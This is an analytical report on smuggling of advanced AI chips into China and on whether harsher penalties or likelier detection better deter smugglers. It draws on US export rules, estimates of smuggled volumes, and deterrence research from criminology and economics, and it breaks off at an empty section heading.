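# Whether harsher penalties or likelier detection better deter AI chip smuggling

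## How AI chips are smuggled and who can be punished

AI chips are processors for training and running artificial-intelligence models. The best known come from the American company Nvidia, whose H100, H200 and newer B200 usually reach customers in servers that each hold several chips. Since October 2022 the United States has required a licence to send the most advanced AI chips to China, and for most of that time it has refused nearly all applications. Smugglers still get large numbers into China through front companies and intermediaries in other countries. A government that wants to reduce smuggling can punish smugglers more heavily or catch more of them, but these approaches require different laws and budgets.

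The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces US export controls, says the restrictions are meant to limit China's ability to buy or make chips critical for military advantage. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) lists better weapons, cyber-espionage and automated disinformation among the dangers.

### The rules since 2022

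The first broad rule, from 7 October 2022, put controls on advanced computing chips and computers containing them, according to BIS's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023). In October 2023, BIS kept the China-wide licence requirement and extended the controls to more products and countries, effective 17 November.

Nvidia responded to the limits with the H20, a weaker chip that it could still sell to China without a licence. Chinese customers imported almost $18 billion worth before Commerce imposed a licence requirement on the H20 in April 2025. Commerce lifted the restriction in July, and China then restricted H20 imports itself. *Diversion and resale* (2026) describes this sequence in a study by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the world's computing power. The Financial Times reported that more than $1 billion in AI chips entered China illegally during the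 few months that Commerce's restriction was in force.

The policy loosened in December 2025, when President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China. BIS put the decision into a rule on 13 January 2026. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) explains that officials now review each application for chips up to the level of the H200 and AMD's MI325X on its merits, instead of starting from a presumption of denial. Faster chips such as the B200 stayed off limits. The think tank IFP (2026) estimated that the rule could permit exports of up to one million chips. In *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, Grunewald (2026) estimated in November that only about 40,000 H200s had actually entered mainland China under the new licences.

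The latest controls, in force since 19 November 2026, require exporters to get a licence before sending advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, so officials can check the buyer before the first shipment leaves. BIS considers the risk of diversion in these countries higher than normal. Diversion means sending goods bought for a permitted buyer or country on to a forbidden one. Companies with headquarters in the United States are exempt if the exporter meets certain reporting requirements. Before the change, a seller could lawfully ship to most buyers in Malaysia without a licence, provided it did not know the chips would go on to China.

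The same rule abolished the AI Diffusion Rule, a January 2025 plan for worldwide licensing that the government never enforced. According to a BIS press release (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote and directed the new rule, though Commerce issued it.

### From the factory to the Chinese buyer

Diversion usually begins with an ordinary server sale. Nvidia designs the chips, factories in Taiwan produce them, and a server maker such as Supermicro or Dell builds them into a machine. Nvidia and the server maker earn their normal price even if the machine ends up in China. US law reaches both companies easily because their offices, staff and assets are in the United States. But a company that honestly did not know where its product was going has generally committed no crime. Its employees may still have committed one, and US prosecutors charged a co-founder of Supermicro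 in March 2026.

The next owner is often a reseller or a regional cloud company, which buys servers and rents out their computing power. Either may be an official Nvidia partner. A reseller earns a dealer's margin and a cloud company earns rent, but both can earn more by passing machines to someone who will pay above the list price. The export rules also cover a chip's re-export from one foreign country to another and its transfer between owners within a country. The United States therefore has formal jurisdiction over a reseller in Singapore, but in practice it needs the local government to investigate, prosecute or hand over the suspect. The one thing it can do alone is cut the firm off from further supply, and a firm whose business is Nvidia servers has a great deal to lose from that.

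Next, a front company supplies an acceptable name for the paperwork and takes a fee or a share of the markup. Grunewald finds a common pattern in the alleged cases, in which a little-known company orders and receives far more AI chips than its business could plausibly use. US law covers what such a company does, but there may be very little to punish. Lawyers call a defendant judgment-proof when it has too few assets, or is too far out of legal reach, for a penalty to have much effect, and a shell company with a rented office fits that description. BIS can place it on the Entity List, a register of foreign parties that nobody may supply with controlled American goods without a licence. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* reports that Commerce listed seven Southeast Asian entities at once on 23 November 2026. A listing makes the company's name useless, but the people behind it can register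 a new one.

Freight agents and brokers in a transit country move the servers onward for a handling fee. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that traces illicit networks through public records, identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. They were worth about $13.4 million, a small fraction of the suspected trade, because the researchers counted only chips that the records named. Whether anyone at this stage faces punishment depends heavily on the country. The United States has extradition treaties with Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, but extradition takes time and goodwill.

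Brokers in China sell the machines fairly openly. The Wall Street Journal counted more than 70 distributors on online marketplaces in mid-2024, and the New York Times found nearly 100 shops claiming to have the chips. Epoch AI notes that these sales break American law but not Chinese law, and that China has no interest in enforcing American law. American prosecutors can still indict a Chinese broker, but the two countries have no extradition treaty, so the indictment has force only if the broker travels or keeps money abroad.

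The buyer at the end of the chain may be a technology company, a data-centre operator or a university. It pays for computing power that it could not lawfully import. C4ADS found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted chips for $1.7 million between July 2025 and January 2026, as part of larger contracts with uncredentialed suppliers. The United States can do little to such a buyer beyond putting it on the Entity List or acting against any business it has in America.

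The amount a buyer pays above the maker's price has to cover all the middlemen. In one deal in Epoch AI's records, chips worth about $50 million at the maker's price resold for $103 million. In another, chips worth $180 million resold for $230 million. The extra profit from breaking the law therefore goes mostly to resellers, front companies and brokers outside the United States, while the firms that American courts can punish most easily earn their usual margin.

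### How many chips get through

Nobody counts smuggled chips directly, so researchers estimate the total. Because chips differ in power, they express it in H100-equivalents, units of computing power equal to one Nvidia H100. The fullest estimate, which Epoch AI published in April 2026, has a median of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled into China through the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median would be roughly a third of all AI computing power in China and about 3% of the world's.

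Epoch AI estimated the figure in two ways, from the amount diverted and the amount resold. The two should roughly match, because every smuggled chip must leave a lawful supply chain outside China and be sold inside China. To estimate diversion, the researchers built a database of allegations from indictments and press investigations in 2024 and 2025, leaving out attempts known to have failed. The allegations totaled almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. The researchers lowered this total to account for claims that might be false or exaggerated, then raised it to account for undiscovered schemes, assuming that about a quarter of diverted computing power is discovered. This gave a median estimate of about 530,000.

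On the resale side, they multiplied the number of vendors in China by the volume each one handles. For 2024, they assumed between 38 and 150 vendors, each selling about 200 to 12,000 chips a year. They allowed for larger dealers during the H20 ban and added a margin for buyers who import chips without a broker. The median estimate was about 700,000 chips.

The two medians are close, considering how little evidence either method has. Combining them also gave a narrower range than either had alone, which is justified only to the extent that their errors are independent. A bigger weakness is that the diversion figure depends on so few cases. Two of them, Supermicro and the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed, account for about nine-tenths of the alleged total, and the Megaspeed case is disputed. Nvidia could not find some 50,000 of Megaspeed's chips in an audit in late 2025. It has since said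 that it found substantially all of them by visiting more warehouses, and Megaspeed denies smuggling. But Grunewald points out that Nvidia told US officials it had visited eight data-centre operators, and two of those operators said they did not have Megaspeed's servers. Epoch AI's model already allows for the possibility that none of the missing chips went to China.

Earlier estimates were somewhat lower. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025), a working paper for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024 alone, with a 90% interval from 20,000 to 800,000. Aqib Zakaria, an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk, extended that estimate through 2025 and got 378,000 chips, or 452,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's count for the same two years is 466,000 chips. The gap is wider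 in computing power than in chips because Epoch AI believes that more of the smuggled chips were recent models, with Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the B200, making up about half of the 2025 flow. The closeness of the three estimates is weaker support than it would be if they were independent, because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS number and Epoch AI modelled the resale side of its estimate on the CNAS method.

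Customs statistics provide a more independent check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of such exports to China, according to Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), in *No Red Flags*, an analysis for the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis, find the same kind of gap continuing into 2026. They calculate that servers reaching China through Indonesia and Malaysia were worth an average of $350,000 to $450,000 each, far too much for ordinary office servers. Such mismatches are common in trade data, the category includes unrestricted machines, and the 2026 figures may include some licensed H200s, but the prices are still hard to explain without AI chips.

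The width of Epoch AI's interval matters more for enforcement than its midpoint. If the true total is near 290,000, most smuggled chips have already led to an indictment or at least an investigation. If it is near 1.6 million, most smugglers have gone unnoticed and smuggling has supplied most of China's AI computing power.

### Renting chips abroad

These figures exclude chips that Chinese companies use without importing them. A Chinese developer can rent servers in a Malaysian data centre and use them over the internet. According to Grunewald, this was generally legal as long as neither the owner of the chips nor its ultimate parent company was headquartered in China. Megaspeed rented Nvidia servers in Southeast Asia to Alibaba and other Chinese companies on this basis. Grunewald estimates that smuggled and rented chips together make up almost half of the computing power available to China.

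The November 2026 rule restricts the remote rental of chips. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go to a data centre supplying significant computing power to companies with headquarters in China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold, equivalent to roughly 760 H100s running together. Data centres that already had such customers have 90 days to obtain a licence. Smaller rentals remain lawful, as do rentals for the recommendation systems of shops and social networks. Nanos and colleagues observe that Chinese companies may also still build data centres inside the United States and use them from abroad. A buyer who can rent has less reason to pay a smuggler, so closing the rental market may send some of that demand back to the brokers.

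### Certainty, severity and celerity

Deterrence means discouraging offences by threatening punishment. Scholars who study it distinguish three properties of a penalty. Certainty is the probability that the authorities catch and punish an offender, whether they intercept the shipment or uncover the scheme after the chips have arrived. Severity is the size of the punishment that a court or agency imposes. Celerity is how soon the punishment follows the offence.

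In the United States, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA) sets most of the penalties for illegally exporting goods with both civilian and military uses, and Congress can raise them by amending the act. Making detection likelier requires investigators, inspections abroad, or a way to locate chips after they are sold. Which approach would do more to reduce the number of chips reaching China may depend on who is being deterred. A fine large enough to alarm a server maker may not deter a shell company in Kuala Lumpur, and a broker in Shenzhen may never be within reach of either harsher penalties or better detection.

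## How a smuggler weighs the risk of being caught against the penalty

The Italian jurist Cesare Beccaria wrote in 1764 that "crimes are more effectually prevented by the certainty, than the severity of punishment". *Forfeiture of Illegal Gains, Attempts, and Implied Risk Preferences* (Mungan and Klick, 2014) quotes this line as the origin of a presumption that legal scholars and social scientists still widely share. A generation after Beccaria, the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham argued that a punishment must outweigh the offender's gain from the offence, so the less certain a punishment is, the harsher it should be. The two positions are compatible, because Beccaria compared how well certainty and severity deter crime, while Bentham explained how severity could make up for a lack of certainty. A government that cannot catch many smugglers is roughly in the situation Bentham addressed.

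### Gains, losses and the break-even probability

Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1974), first published in 1968, turned these ideas into an economic model. In the model, a person commits an offence if it has a higher expected utility than any other use of the same time and money. Expected utility is the satisfaction from each possible outcome, weighted by the chance of that outcome. The model explains why some people become criminals by how their benefits and costs differ from other people's, without a theory of criminal character.

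A smuggler makes a profit G if his scheme works and takes a loss L if the authorities catch him, which happens with probability p. If he is neutral about risk, he goes ahead when his expected gain, (1−p)G, is greater than his expected loss, pL. He breaks even when p equals G/(G+L).

A hypothetical broker buys servers for $10 million and has a Chinese buyer ready to pay $15 million. His 50% markup is between the markups on the two deals in Epoch AI's records. If the sale goes through, he makes $5 million. If officials seize the shipment and arrest him, he loses the $10 million he paid and serves a prison sentence that he would pay $2 million to avoid. His L is therefore $12 million and his break-even probability is 5/17, or about 29%, so he ships if he thinks the risk of being caught is lower than that.

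Most of what this broker stands to lose is merchandise, so a change in the sentence makes little difference to him. If Congress made the sentence harsh enough that he would pay $4 million to avoid it, twice the present amount, the break-even probability would fall only to 5/19, or 26%. If he believes he has a 20% chance of being caught, the harsher sentence would not stop him, but raising the chance to 30% instead would. For prison alone to deter him at 20%, he would have to be willing to pay $10 million to avoid it, five times the present amount. At 10%, the figure would be $35 million.

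These results depend on the assumed $2 million. A broker with young children and a legitimate business might pay $20 million to stay out of prison. That broker's break-even probability is already only 5/35, or 14%, and a sentence the broker would pay $40 million to avoid lowers it to 9%.

The outcome also depends on when the authorities find out. The example assumes that officials stop the servers before delivery. If investigators uncover the scheme a year later, the broker has already collected his $15 million. If a court confiscates all of it, he is $12 million worse off than if he had never started, the same as if the servers had been seized. If the money is in an account that no American court can reach, he loses only the $2 million sentence and comes out $3 million ahead, so he would smuggle even if he were sure of conviction.

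The standard model, including Becker's, assumes that the offender keeps his gain even after conviction. Mungan and Klick add a term for the share he forfeits, and separately consider the chance that the police stop him before he finishes. They conclude that spending on prevention is more cost-effective than spending on later investigation when the authorities can recover little after the crime, which bears directly on chips. Interdiction also keeps the servers out of China, whereas a conviction after delivery can only discourage future shipments.

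### Attitudes to risk

Whether likelier or harsher punishment deters more also depends on the offender's attitude toward risk. The fair comparison is between equal percentage increases in each, because prison time and probability are not measured in the same units.

In Becker's model, the offender keeps the gain G and receives a penalty f if convicted. A risk-neutral offender cares only about the average result, so he weighs the gain against the expected penalty, which is the probability of conviction p multiplied by f. Raising either p or f by 20% raises the expected penalty by 20%, so both changes deter him equally. *On the Disutility and Discounting of Imprisonment and the Theory of Deterrence* (Polinsky and Shavell, 1999) illustrates this with a ten-year prison sentence, a 50% chance of capture, and an offender who suffers 3 units of harm for each year in prison. The expected harm is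 15 units, and it rises to 18 if either the sentence increases to twelve years or the chance of capture increases to 60%.

For a risk-averse offender, each additional unit of punishment hurts more than the one before. Polinsky and Shavell represent this by squaring the number of years. A ten-year sentence with a 50% chance of capture then has an expected disutility of 50. Raising the chance of capture by a fifth, to 60%, increases that to 60, while lengthening the sentence by a fifth, to 12 years, increases it to 72. Severity therefore has the greater effect on such a person.

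For a risk-seeking offender, by contrast, the first part of a punishment hurts most. Suppose the first year in prison does 200 units of harm to the offender and each later year only 10. The expected harm from the ten-year sentence is 145. Two more years raise it to 155, while the higher chance of capture raises it to 174. Polinsky and Shavell think white-collar offenders are probably like this, because disgrace and lost earning power come mainly from having gone to prison at all rather than from the length of the stay. Someone can therefore be risk-seeking about prison terms but quite cautious with money.

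Becker reported that people with judicial experience commonly believe changing the probability of punishment affects offences more than changing its severity. In his model, this implies that offenders are risk-seeking, at least over the range of punishments they face. Later scholars found that conclusion troubling because law-abiding people mostly dislike risk, and it seemed odd that criminals would differ.

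The broker's expected loss, compared with a successful sale, is p(G+L), which includes the profit he gives up. Congress can change only the statutory part of that sum. At a 20% risk of capture, his expected profit is $1.6 million. Raising the risk by one-fifth, to 24%, cuts it to $0.92 million. Raising the cost of the sentence to him by one-fifth cuts it only to $1.52 million, and raising all of L by one-fifth cuts it to $1.12 million. He therefore responds more to certainty than to severity, even though he is risk-neutral. Mungan and Klick prove the general result and show that it extends to some risk-averse offenders. They note that the two effects are equal if severity includes the forfeited gain, but that researchers do not ordinarily use the word that way.

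### The case for rare but heavy punishment

None of this shows which policy is more cost-effective. Investigators, inspectors and trials cost money, while a legislature can lengthen sentences at little immediate expense. Becker observed that if offenders care only about the expected penalty, a government can halve the probability of punishment, double the penalty and get the same deterrence with fewer police. In the model, the government can keep repeating this step, so the cheapest policy is a tiny probability of an enormous penalty. The case is stronger when the penalty is a fine, which transfers money to the public and costs society almost nothing beyond collection.

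Polinsky and Shavell extend the argument to prison. In their example, offenders first face a four-year sentence and a 30% chance of capture. If the sentence rises to five years and the chance of capture falls to 24%, a risk-neutral offender still expects 1.2 years in prison. The number of offences and the cost of the prisons stay the same, but the government spends less on catching people. At the example's maximum sentence of thirty years, the chance of capture could fall to 4%. If offenders are risk-averse, the saving is larger, because the chance of capture under the five-year sentence can fall to 19.2% and the prisons hold fewer people.

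The result can reverse for offenders who mind the first year in prison most. After the same increase from four years to five, the government can lower the chance of capture only to 28.75% without weakening deterrence. The average offender then spends 1.44 years in prison instead of 1.2, and the extra prison costs may exceed the savings on enforcement. In one of Polinsky and Shavell's numerical examples, the best policy is a one-year sentence with an 11% chance of capture, although the law would permit thirty years.

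Both works are about how to minimise the total cost of crime and its control. A government that sees smuggled chips as a national security threat would accept higher enforcement costs than one dealing with petty theft. Becker noted that a state aiming only at deterrence could raise both the probability of being caught and the penalty until almost nobody offended. He also rejected Bentham's rule as a general guide, because it holds if the probability is fixed, but a government that can set both will often want to raise them together when an offence becomes more harmful.

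Very harsh penalties may also make punishment less certain. Becker suggested that judges and juries become less willing to convict when the punishment is extreme, which makes each conviction more expensive to obtain. Officials in Malaysia or Singapore could be similarly reluctant to hand over a suspected chip smuggler.

### Offenders who cannot pay

The argument for large fines assumes that the offender can pay them. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell 1986) is the standard analysis of people and firms that can't pay in full for the harm they cause, though it deals with accidents rather than crime. In a later model (Shavell 2005), such people take up a dangerous activity too often because they will never have to pay for all of the harm.

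A shell company is an extreme case. A fine of four times the value of the sale would be $60 million on the broker's $15 million deal. Added to the $12 million he already stands to lose, it would lower the break-even probability to 5/77, or about 6.5%. But if the seller is a company with no assets except the servers, and its owner is beyond the reach of US courts, the government collects nothing and nobody goes to prison. The loss is then only the $10 million of merchandise, and the break-even probability is 5/15, or 33%, however large the fine is. If the owner bought the servers with somebody else's money, he may have almost nothing to lose.

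Others in the supply chain risk far more relative to what they gain. A salesperson at a server maker might expect a $50,000 bonus from a suspicious order. If caught, the salesperson would lose perhaps $1 million in future earnings and face a prison sentence, which we again value at $2 million. The break-even probability of being caught is therefore 0.05/3.05, or 1.6%. A large listed server maker might earn $1 million on the same $10 million sale. If it knowingly broke the law and was fined four times the sale, it could pay the $40 million, so its break-even probability is 1/41, or 2.4%.

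| Offender | Profit if undetected | Loss if caught | Break-even probability | Break-even if the legal penalty doubles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broker within reach of the courts | $5 million | $12 million | 29% | 26% |
| Empty shell company, owner out of reach | $5 million | $10 million | 33% | 33% |
| Salaried employee | $50,000 | $3 million | 1.6% | 1.0% |
| Large listed company | $1 million | $40 million | 2.4% | 1.2% |

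All these figures are illustrative. In the last column, the legal penalty is the fine for the two companies and the cost of the prison sentence for the two people. When the possible loss is many times the gain, as it is for the listed company, doubling the loss almost halves the break-even probability, so harsher penalties deter about as well as the simple theory predicts. They have no effect on the shell company. The listed company could also lose other customers or its permission to export, which might cost it much more than any fine.

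A low break-even probability does not guarantee compliance. The threshold applies to decisions made in the company's interest, but an employee may book the sale for the bonus and hope that nobody checks. A threshold of 1.6% deters him only if he believes that the real risk of being caught is higher.

### Long sentences, small probabilities and delay

Prison can deter some people who have no money to lose, but each added year deters less than the one before. One reason is that people discount the future, giving less weight to events the further off they are. Polinsky and Shavell calculate that for someone who discounts the future at 10% a year, doubling a sentence from five years to ten increases its deterrent weight by only 62%. At a rate of 25%, making a ten-year sentence 20% longer adds about 4% to its deterrent weight, while a 20% increase in the chance of capture adds the full 20%. They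 note that many criminologists think offenders focus more on the present than other people do, which would make sense, since a distant punishment deters such people least.

Suppose the broker would pay $2 million to avoid five years in prison and discounts future years at 10%. Avoiding ten years would then be worth $3.2 million to him, and avoiding thirty years only about $5 million. Even a thirty-year term would leave his break-even probability at 25%.

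Discounting can affect the gain as well as the penalty, because someone in prison has to wait to enjoy whatever money he has kept. *Discounting and Criminals' Implied Risk Preferences* (Mungan and Klick, 2015) shows that offenders who discount future monetary benefits can respond more to the certainty of punishment than to its severity, even if they are risk-averse and even if every additional year in prison is as bad as the first.

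When punishment is rare, deterrence also depends heavily on how accurately the offender estimates p. He has to guess it from his own experience, what other dealers tell him and the cases he reads about. Guessing half a percentage point too low hardly matters if the true probability is 30%, but if it is 1%, the same mistake raises the loss needed to deter the broker from $495 million to $995 million. If he treats a chance that small as zero, no penalty deters him. Smugglers may also overestimate the danger for a time after a well-publicised arrest, in which case a few heavy sentences would deter more than the arithmetic implies. But a dealer who has made several deliveries without trouble has reason to lower his estimate.

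Delay weakens the threat further. If the broker's sentence begins five years after the offence, a 10% discount rate reduces its present cost from $2 million to about $1.2 million. That alone changes his break-even probability by less than two percentage points, because he would still lose the servers at once. A slow investigation has a larger effect by giving him time to sell the servers, move the proceeds and make more deliveries. A quick seizure prevents all of this, so speed matters more in seizing the goods and money than in starting the prison sentence.

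### Repeated shipments

A smuggler's cumulative risk of discovery grows with each shipment. If each shipment has an independent chance q of discovery, the chance that the authorities discover at least one of n is 1−(1−q)^n. At 5% per shipment, it is about 40% after ten. Stigler (1974), in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws*, used this formula to explain why a criminal has reason to prefer a few very large offences to many small ones. He added that the chance of detection rises after each arrest, because the police learn the offender's habits, and that the police also look harder for larger offences.

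The broker still has reason to continue even though the cumulative 40% risk exceeds his 29% threshold, because his profits accumulate too. If a discovery means only losing that shipment and serving the sentence for it, each delivery carries a separate 5% risk and has an expected profit of $4.15 million, so he has as much reason to make the hundredth as the first. Even if the first discovery puts him out of business, a plan for ten shipments has an expected profit of about $33 million.

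The calculation changes if one discovery exposes all the earlier shipments, as may happen when investigators seize a broker's phone or accounts. Suppose the broker then forfeits all his past profits and receives a sentence that costs him $2 million for every shipment he has made. With each new delivery, he risks losing more for the same $5 million profit. At a 5% risk per shipment, the twelfth delivery is just worth making and the thirteenth is not. This assumes that he is safe once he stops. If old records can still lead to him, he has less reason to stop.

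Doubling the sentence for each shipment makes the smuggler stop after nine shipments instead of twelve, since the tenth would exactly break even. Doubling the risk of being caught to 10% per shipment makes him stop after five. A higher risk makes him more likely to lose everything he has accumulated, while a longer sentence adds only to the prison part of his loss.

The example also shows the value of marginal deterrence, economists' term for discouraging someone who is already committing a smaller offence from committing a larger one. Stigler's illustration was a thief who will lose a hand for taking $5 and so may as well take $5,000. If the first smuggled server already brings the longest sentence a judge will impose, further servers add nothing to the prison term. If the broker faced a flat sentence equivalent to a $2 million loss, however many shipments he had made, he would continue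 to the seventeenth delivery instead of stopping after the twelfth. Raising the penalty for every violation to the same high level may therefore discourage some people from starting while giving established smugglers less reason to stop.

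## Evidence from ordinary crime

Most of what researchers know about deterrence comes from studies of street crime. Police forces record thousands of thefts and assaults a year, and governments change patrols and sentences often enough for researchers to compare the results.

People usually cite two reviews for the view that certainty deters more than severity. In *Deterrence*, the criminologist Nagin (2013) concluded that studies of extra police consistently find a deterrent effect, while studies of lengthening already long prison sentences find a modest one at most. In *Criminal Deterrence*, Chalfin and McCrary (2017) reviewed economic research, mostly from the previous twenty years. They found considerable evidence that crime responds to police and to attractive lawful jobs, but far less that it responds to the severity of punishment. They called the overall evidence for deterrence mixed.

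These claims are narrower than they may sound. In a later essay, also called *Deterrence*, Nagin points out that the probability of punishment is the product of several probabilities, including those of arrest after a crime, prosecution after arrest and conviction after prosecution. Suppose investigators identify 20% of smugglers, prosecutors charge half of those, and the authorities get half of the accused into court. A smuggler's chance of facing trial is then 5%. Doubling any one of the three proportions would double that chance, but almost all the research concerns the first. Nagin therefore claims only that the certainty of apprehension deters more than the severity of the punishment. In Nagin's view, there is no evidence on whether mandatory prison after arrest deters anyone.

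Summaries also tend to omit the qualification about already long sentences. The National Institute of Justice, the research arm of the US Justice Department, based its *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016) on Nagin's work and called the certainty of being caught "a vastly more powerful deterrent than the punishment". Durlauf and Nagin had reached much the same conclusions as the later reviews, and in an earlier draft they described those conclusions as tentative.

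### More police

Comparing cities can be misleading because places with more crime tend to hire more police. Researchers therefore look for changes in policing that crime did not cause. In September 1944, for example, the German occupiers of Denmark arrested all of the country's police. Robbery and other street crimes then rose sharply, but fraud rose less, according to an account that Nagin cites.

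A police deployment in Buenos Aires provided a more precise test. After terrorists bombed the city's main Jewish centre in July 1994, the authorities posted police at all Jewish institutions, day and night. They chose these locations to prevent another bombing, not to reduce car theft. In work presented at the Brookings Institution, the economists Di Tella and Schargrodsky compared car thefts before and after the attack in places with and without guards. Thefts fell by about 75% on the guarded blocks, with no appreciable effect beyond the guards' immediate area.

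Thefts can fall on guarded blocks without falling across the city. Donohue, Ho and Leahy reanalysed the case in *Do Police Reduce Crime?* (2013) and found evidence consistent with displacement, meaning that some thieves may have moved to other streets.

Displacement seems to be less of a problem with hot-spots policing, which concentrates patrols at the few addresses where most crime occurs. Nagin describes a randomised experiment in which police roughly doubled patrols at some of these addresses, and calls about crime fell by 6% to 13%. Seven of the nine evaluations in one review found significant reductions in crime. None found much crime moving to the surrounding streets, and in some cases crime fell there too.

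The deterrent effect of a single police operation can be brief. *Is Crime Displacement Inevitable?* (2025) examines crackdowns in Fortaleza, Brazil, in which officers conspicuously stop and check vehicles. Some deterrence remained for about 36 hours after a mobile operation, then faded over the following days. Assigning more officers to an operation made no significant difference.

The best estimates of how overall police numbers affect crime come from Chalfin and McCrary's *Are U.S. Cities Underpoliced?* (2018), which uses data from medium and large American cities between 1960 and 2010 and corrects for errors in the recorded number of officers. It reports elasticities, the percentage change in crime for a 1% change in police, of about −0.34 for violent crime and −0.17 for property crime. A 10% increase in officers should therefore reduce violent crime by about 3.4% and property crime by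 about 1.7%. These elasticities don't measure how crime responds to the chance of arrest, which may rise by more or less than 10% when the force grows by 10%.

Police can deter crime by catching offenders afterwards or by being present where someone might otherwise offend. Nagin calls officers in the second role sentinels and thinks they account for most of the deterrence from policing. Studies found that responding faster to emergency calls did not help police catch offenders, often because the victim called long after the offender had left. Nagin thinks better investigations probably do not raise the risk of arrest much either. So the evidence that likelier detection deters crime is largely evidence for visible guarding. An export-control agent who reconstructs a shipment a year after delivery works more like a detective than a guard.

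### Longer sentences

A longer sentence can reduce crime without deterring anybody, because people cannot steal cars while they are in prison. Criminologists call this incapacitation. Many older studies compared crime rates with the number of people in prison, which did not separate incapacitation from deterrence. More crime also leads to more imprisonment, so cause and effect were hard to tell apart. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, add that the imprisonment rate is a result of decisions about whom to imprison and for how long, rather than a policy itself, and that these decisions can have very different effects on crime.

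Research on police has the same difficulty, since more officers may also put more people in prison. The Fortaleza study tested for this by checking whether operations that seized more vehicles prevented more violent crime. The results suggested that deterrence was the main mechanism.

One way to isolate the deterrent effect of sentences is to study people just as the punishment they face changes. In Florida, offenders who turn 18 move from juvenile to adult courts, where sentences are much harsher. A drop in offending right at 18 could not be due to incapacitation, because nobody has yet served any of the extra time. Lee and McCrary, in *The Deterrence Effect of Prison*, looked for such a drop in felony arrest records. They estimated a 2% decline in the log-odds of offending, which for a rare event is nearly the same as a 2% decline in its probability. The data ruled out a decline of 11%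 or more. The elasticity of offending with respect to sentence length was no more negative than −0.13, so sentences 10% longer would reduce offending by about 1.3% at most.

That result applies to young offenders, who may be the least likely to think about a distant release date. In *Crime, Punishment, and Myopia*, an earlier version of the work, Lee and McCrary (2005) explained that longer sentences make crime much less attractive only to people who discount the future fairly little. In *What Really Works Against Youth Crime?*, Doleac (2025) says that swift and certain punishment matters more than sentence length for adults too, but especially for impulsive teenagers.

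Adults did respond to California's three-strikes law, under which a third serious conviction could bring 25 years to life. The economists Helland and Tabarrok, whose method Nagin describes, compared offenders who had two strike convictions with offenders who had one and had stood trial for another strike offence but were convicted of a lesser offence. The groups were similar in age, race and time spent in prison, yet those with two strikes had 17% to 20% fewer felony arrests afterwards.

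This is good evidence that severity can deter, but Helland and Tabarrok calculated that imprisoning someone for 25 years or more probably cost far more than the crimes it prevented. In *Measuring Criminal Spillovers* (Marginal Revolution, 2009), Tabarrok wrote that the law deterred crime, but that it was less clear whether it deterred enough to be good policy. The post quotes California's attorney general, who was pleased that the law was driving parolees to other states. Some of the crime California avoided may therefore have happened elsewhere.

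Very long sentences may also give offenders a reason to do something worse. Marvell and Moody (2001), in *Lethal effects of three strikes*, studied the 24 states that passed three-strikes laws between 1993 and 1995. Homicides were 10% to 12% higher in the short run and 23% to 29% higher in the long run, with little sign of a compensating fall in other crime. Marvell and Moody suggest that a few criminals facing a third strike killed victims and witnesses to avoid identification, which is the marginal deterrence problem Stigler described. Their comparison of states over time is weaker evidence than Helland and Tabarrok's comparison of similar individuals, because something else may have changed in those states at the same time.

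The strongest evidence that harsher penalties deter crime comes from Italy, where parliament passed a collective pardon in July 2006. The pardon released about a third of all prisoners, according to *The Political Cost of Being Soft on Crime* (Drago, Galbiati and Sobbrio, 2020). Anyone who reoffended would have to serve the rest of the old sentence as well as the new one. Two people with the same original sentence could leave prison on the same day, one with three months left to serve if they reoffended and the other with thirty, because they had entered prison at different times.

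Drago, Galbiati and Vertova (2009), in *The Deterrent Effects of Prison*, found that each additional month of expected sentence lowered the chance of reoffending by 0.16 percentage points. At that rate, another year would lower it by about two points. Over seven months, the elasticity of reoffending with respect to expected sentence was −0.74. In magnitude, that is more than five times the largest elasticity that Lee and McCrary's estimates allow, and larger than the police elasticities. But a prisoner with an extra month left to serve had also served one month less. If time in prison makes people more likely to reoffend, part of the apparent deterrence comes from having served less time.

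The Italians may have responded so much more than the Floridians because they had all just been in prison and knew what another month there was like. Each of them also knew exactly how many months were at stake, whereas a Florida teenager would have had to find out what adult courts do and guess how it applied to him.

Short jail sentences can also have a strong effect when people expect them soon. In a randomised trial of ways to collect unpaid court fines, Weisburd, Einat and Kowalski found that the imminent threat of jail, even for a short period, was a powerful incentive to pay, an effect they called "the miracle of the cells". Jail was both likely and unpleasant, and Nagin cites the result as a reminder that certainty deters only if the consequence is unpleasant enough.

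By contrast, a programme in Richmond, Virginia, that moved gun cases to the federal courts to obtain much longer sentences had no apparent deterrent effect. Nagin reconciles these results by proposing that the first months or years of a sentence deter substantially and later ones add little. The Italian result fits this explanation reasonably well if a few extra months greatly lengthened the sentences the former prisoners otherwise expected. But studies of debtors, teenagers and repeat felons cannot show how long a sentence must be before extra time adds little deterrence for any other group.

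Some recent statements go further than this evidence allows. In Erasmus School of Law's *Harsher punishments, a safer society?*, the Dutch criminologist Malouke Kuiper says that years of research have found no evidence that harsher punishments reduce crime. The Californian and Italian studies provide such evidence, even if the effects were costly or specific to one group. *How Legal Punishment Affects Crime*, a 2025 review by Van Rooij, Kuiper and Piquero, is more cautious. It identifies 13 ways in which punishment can change offending, five that reduce it and eight that increase it, and finds the evidence for many of them mixed and inconclusive.

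### Swift punishment and the HOPE programme

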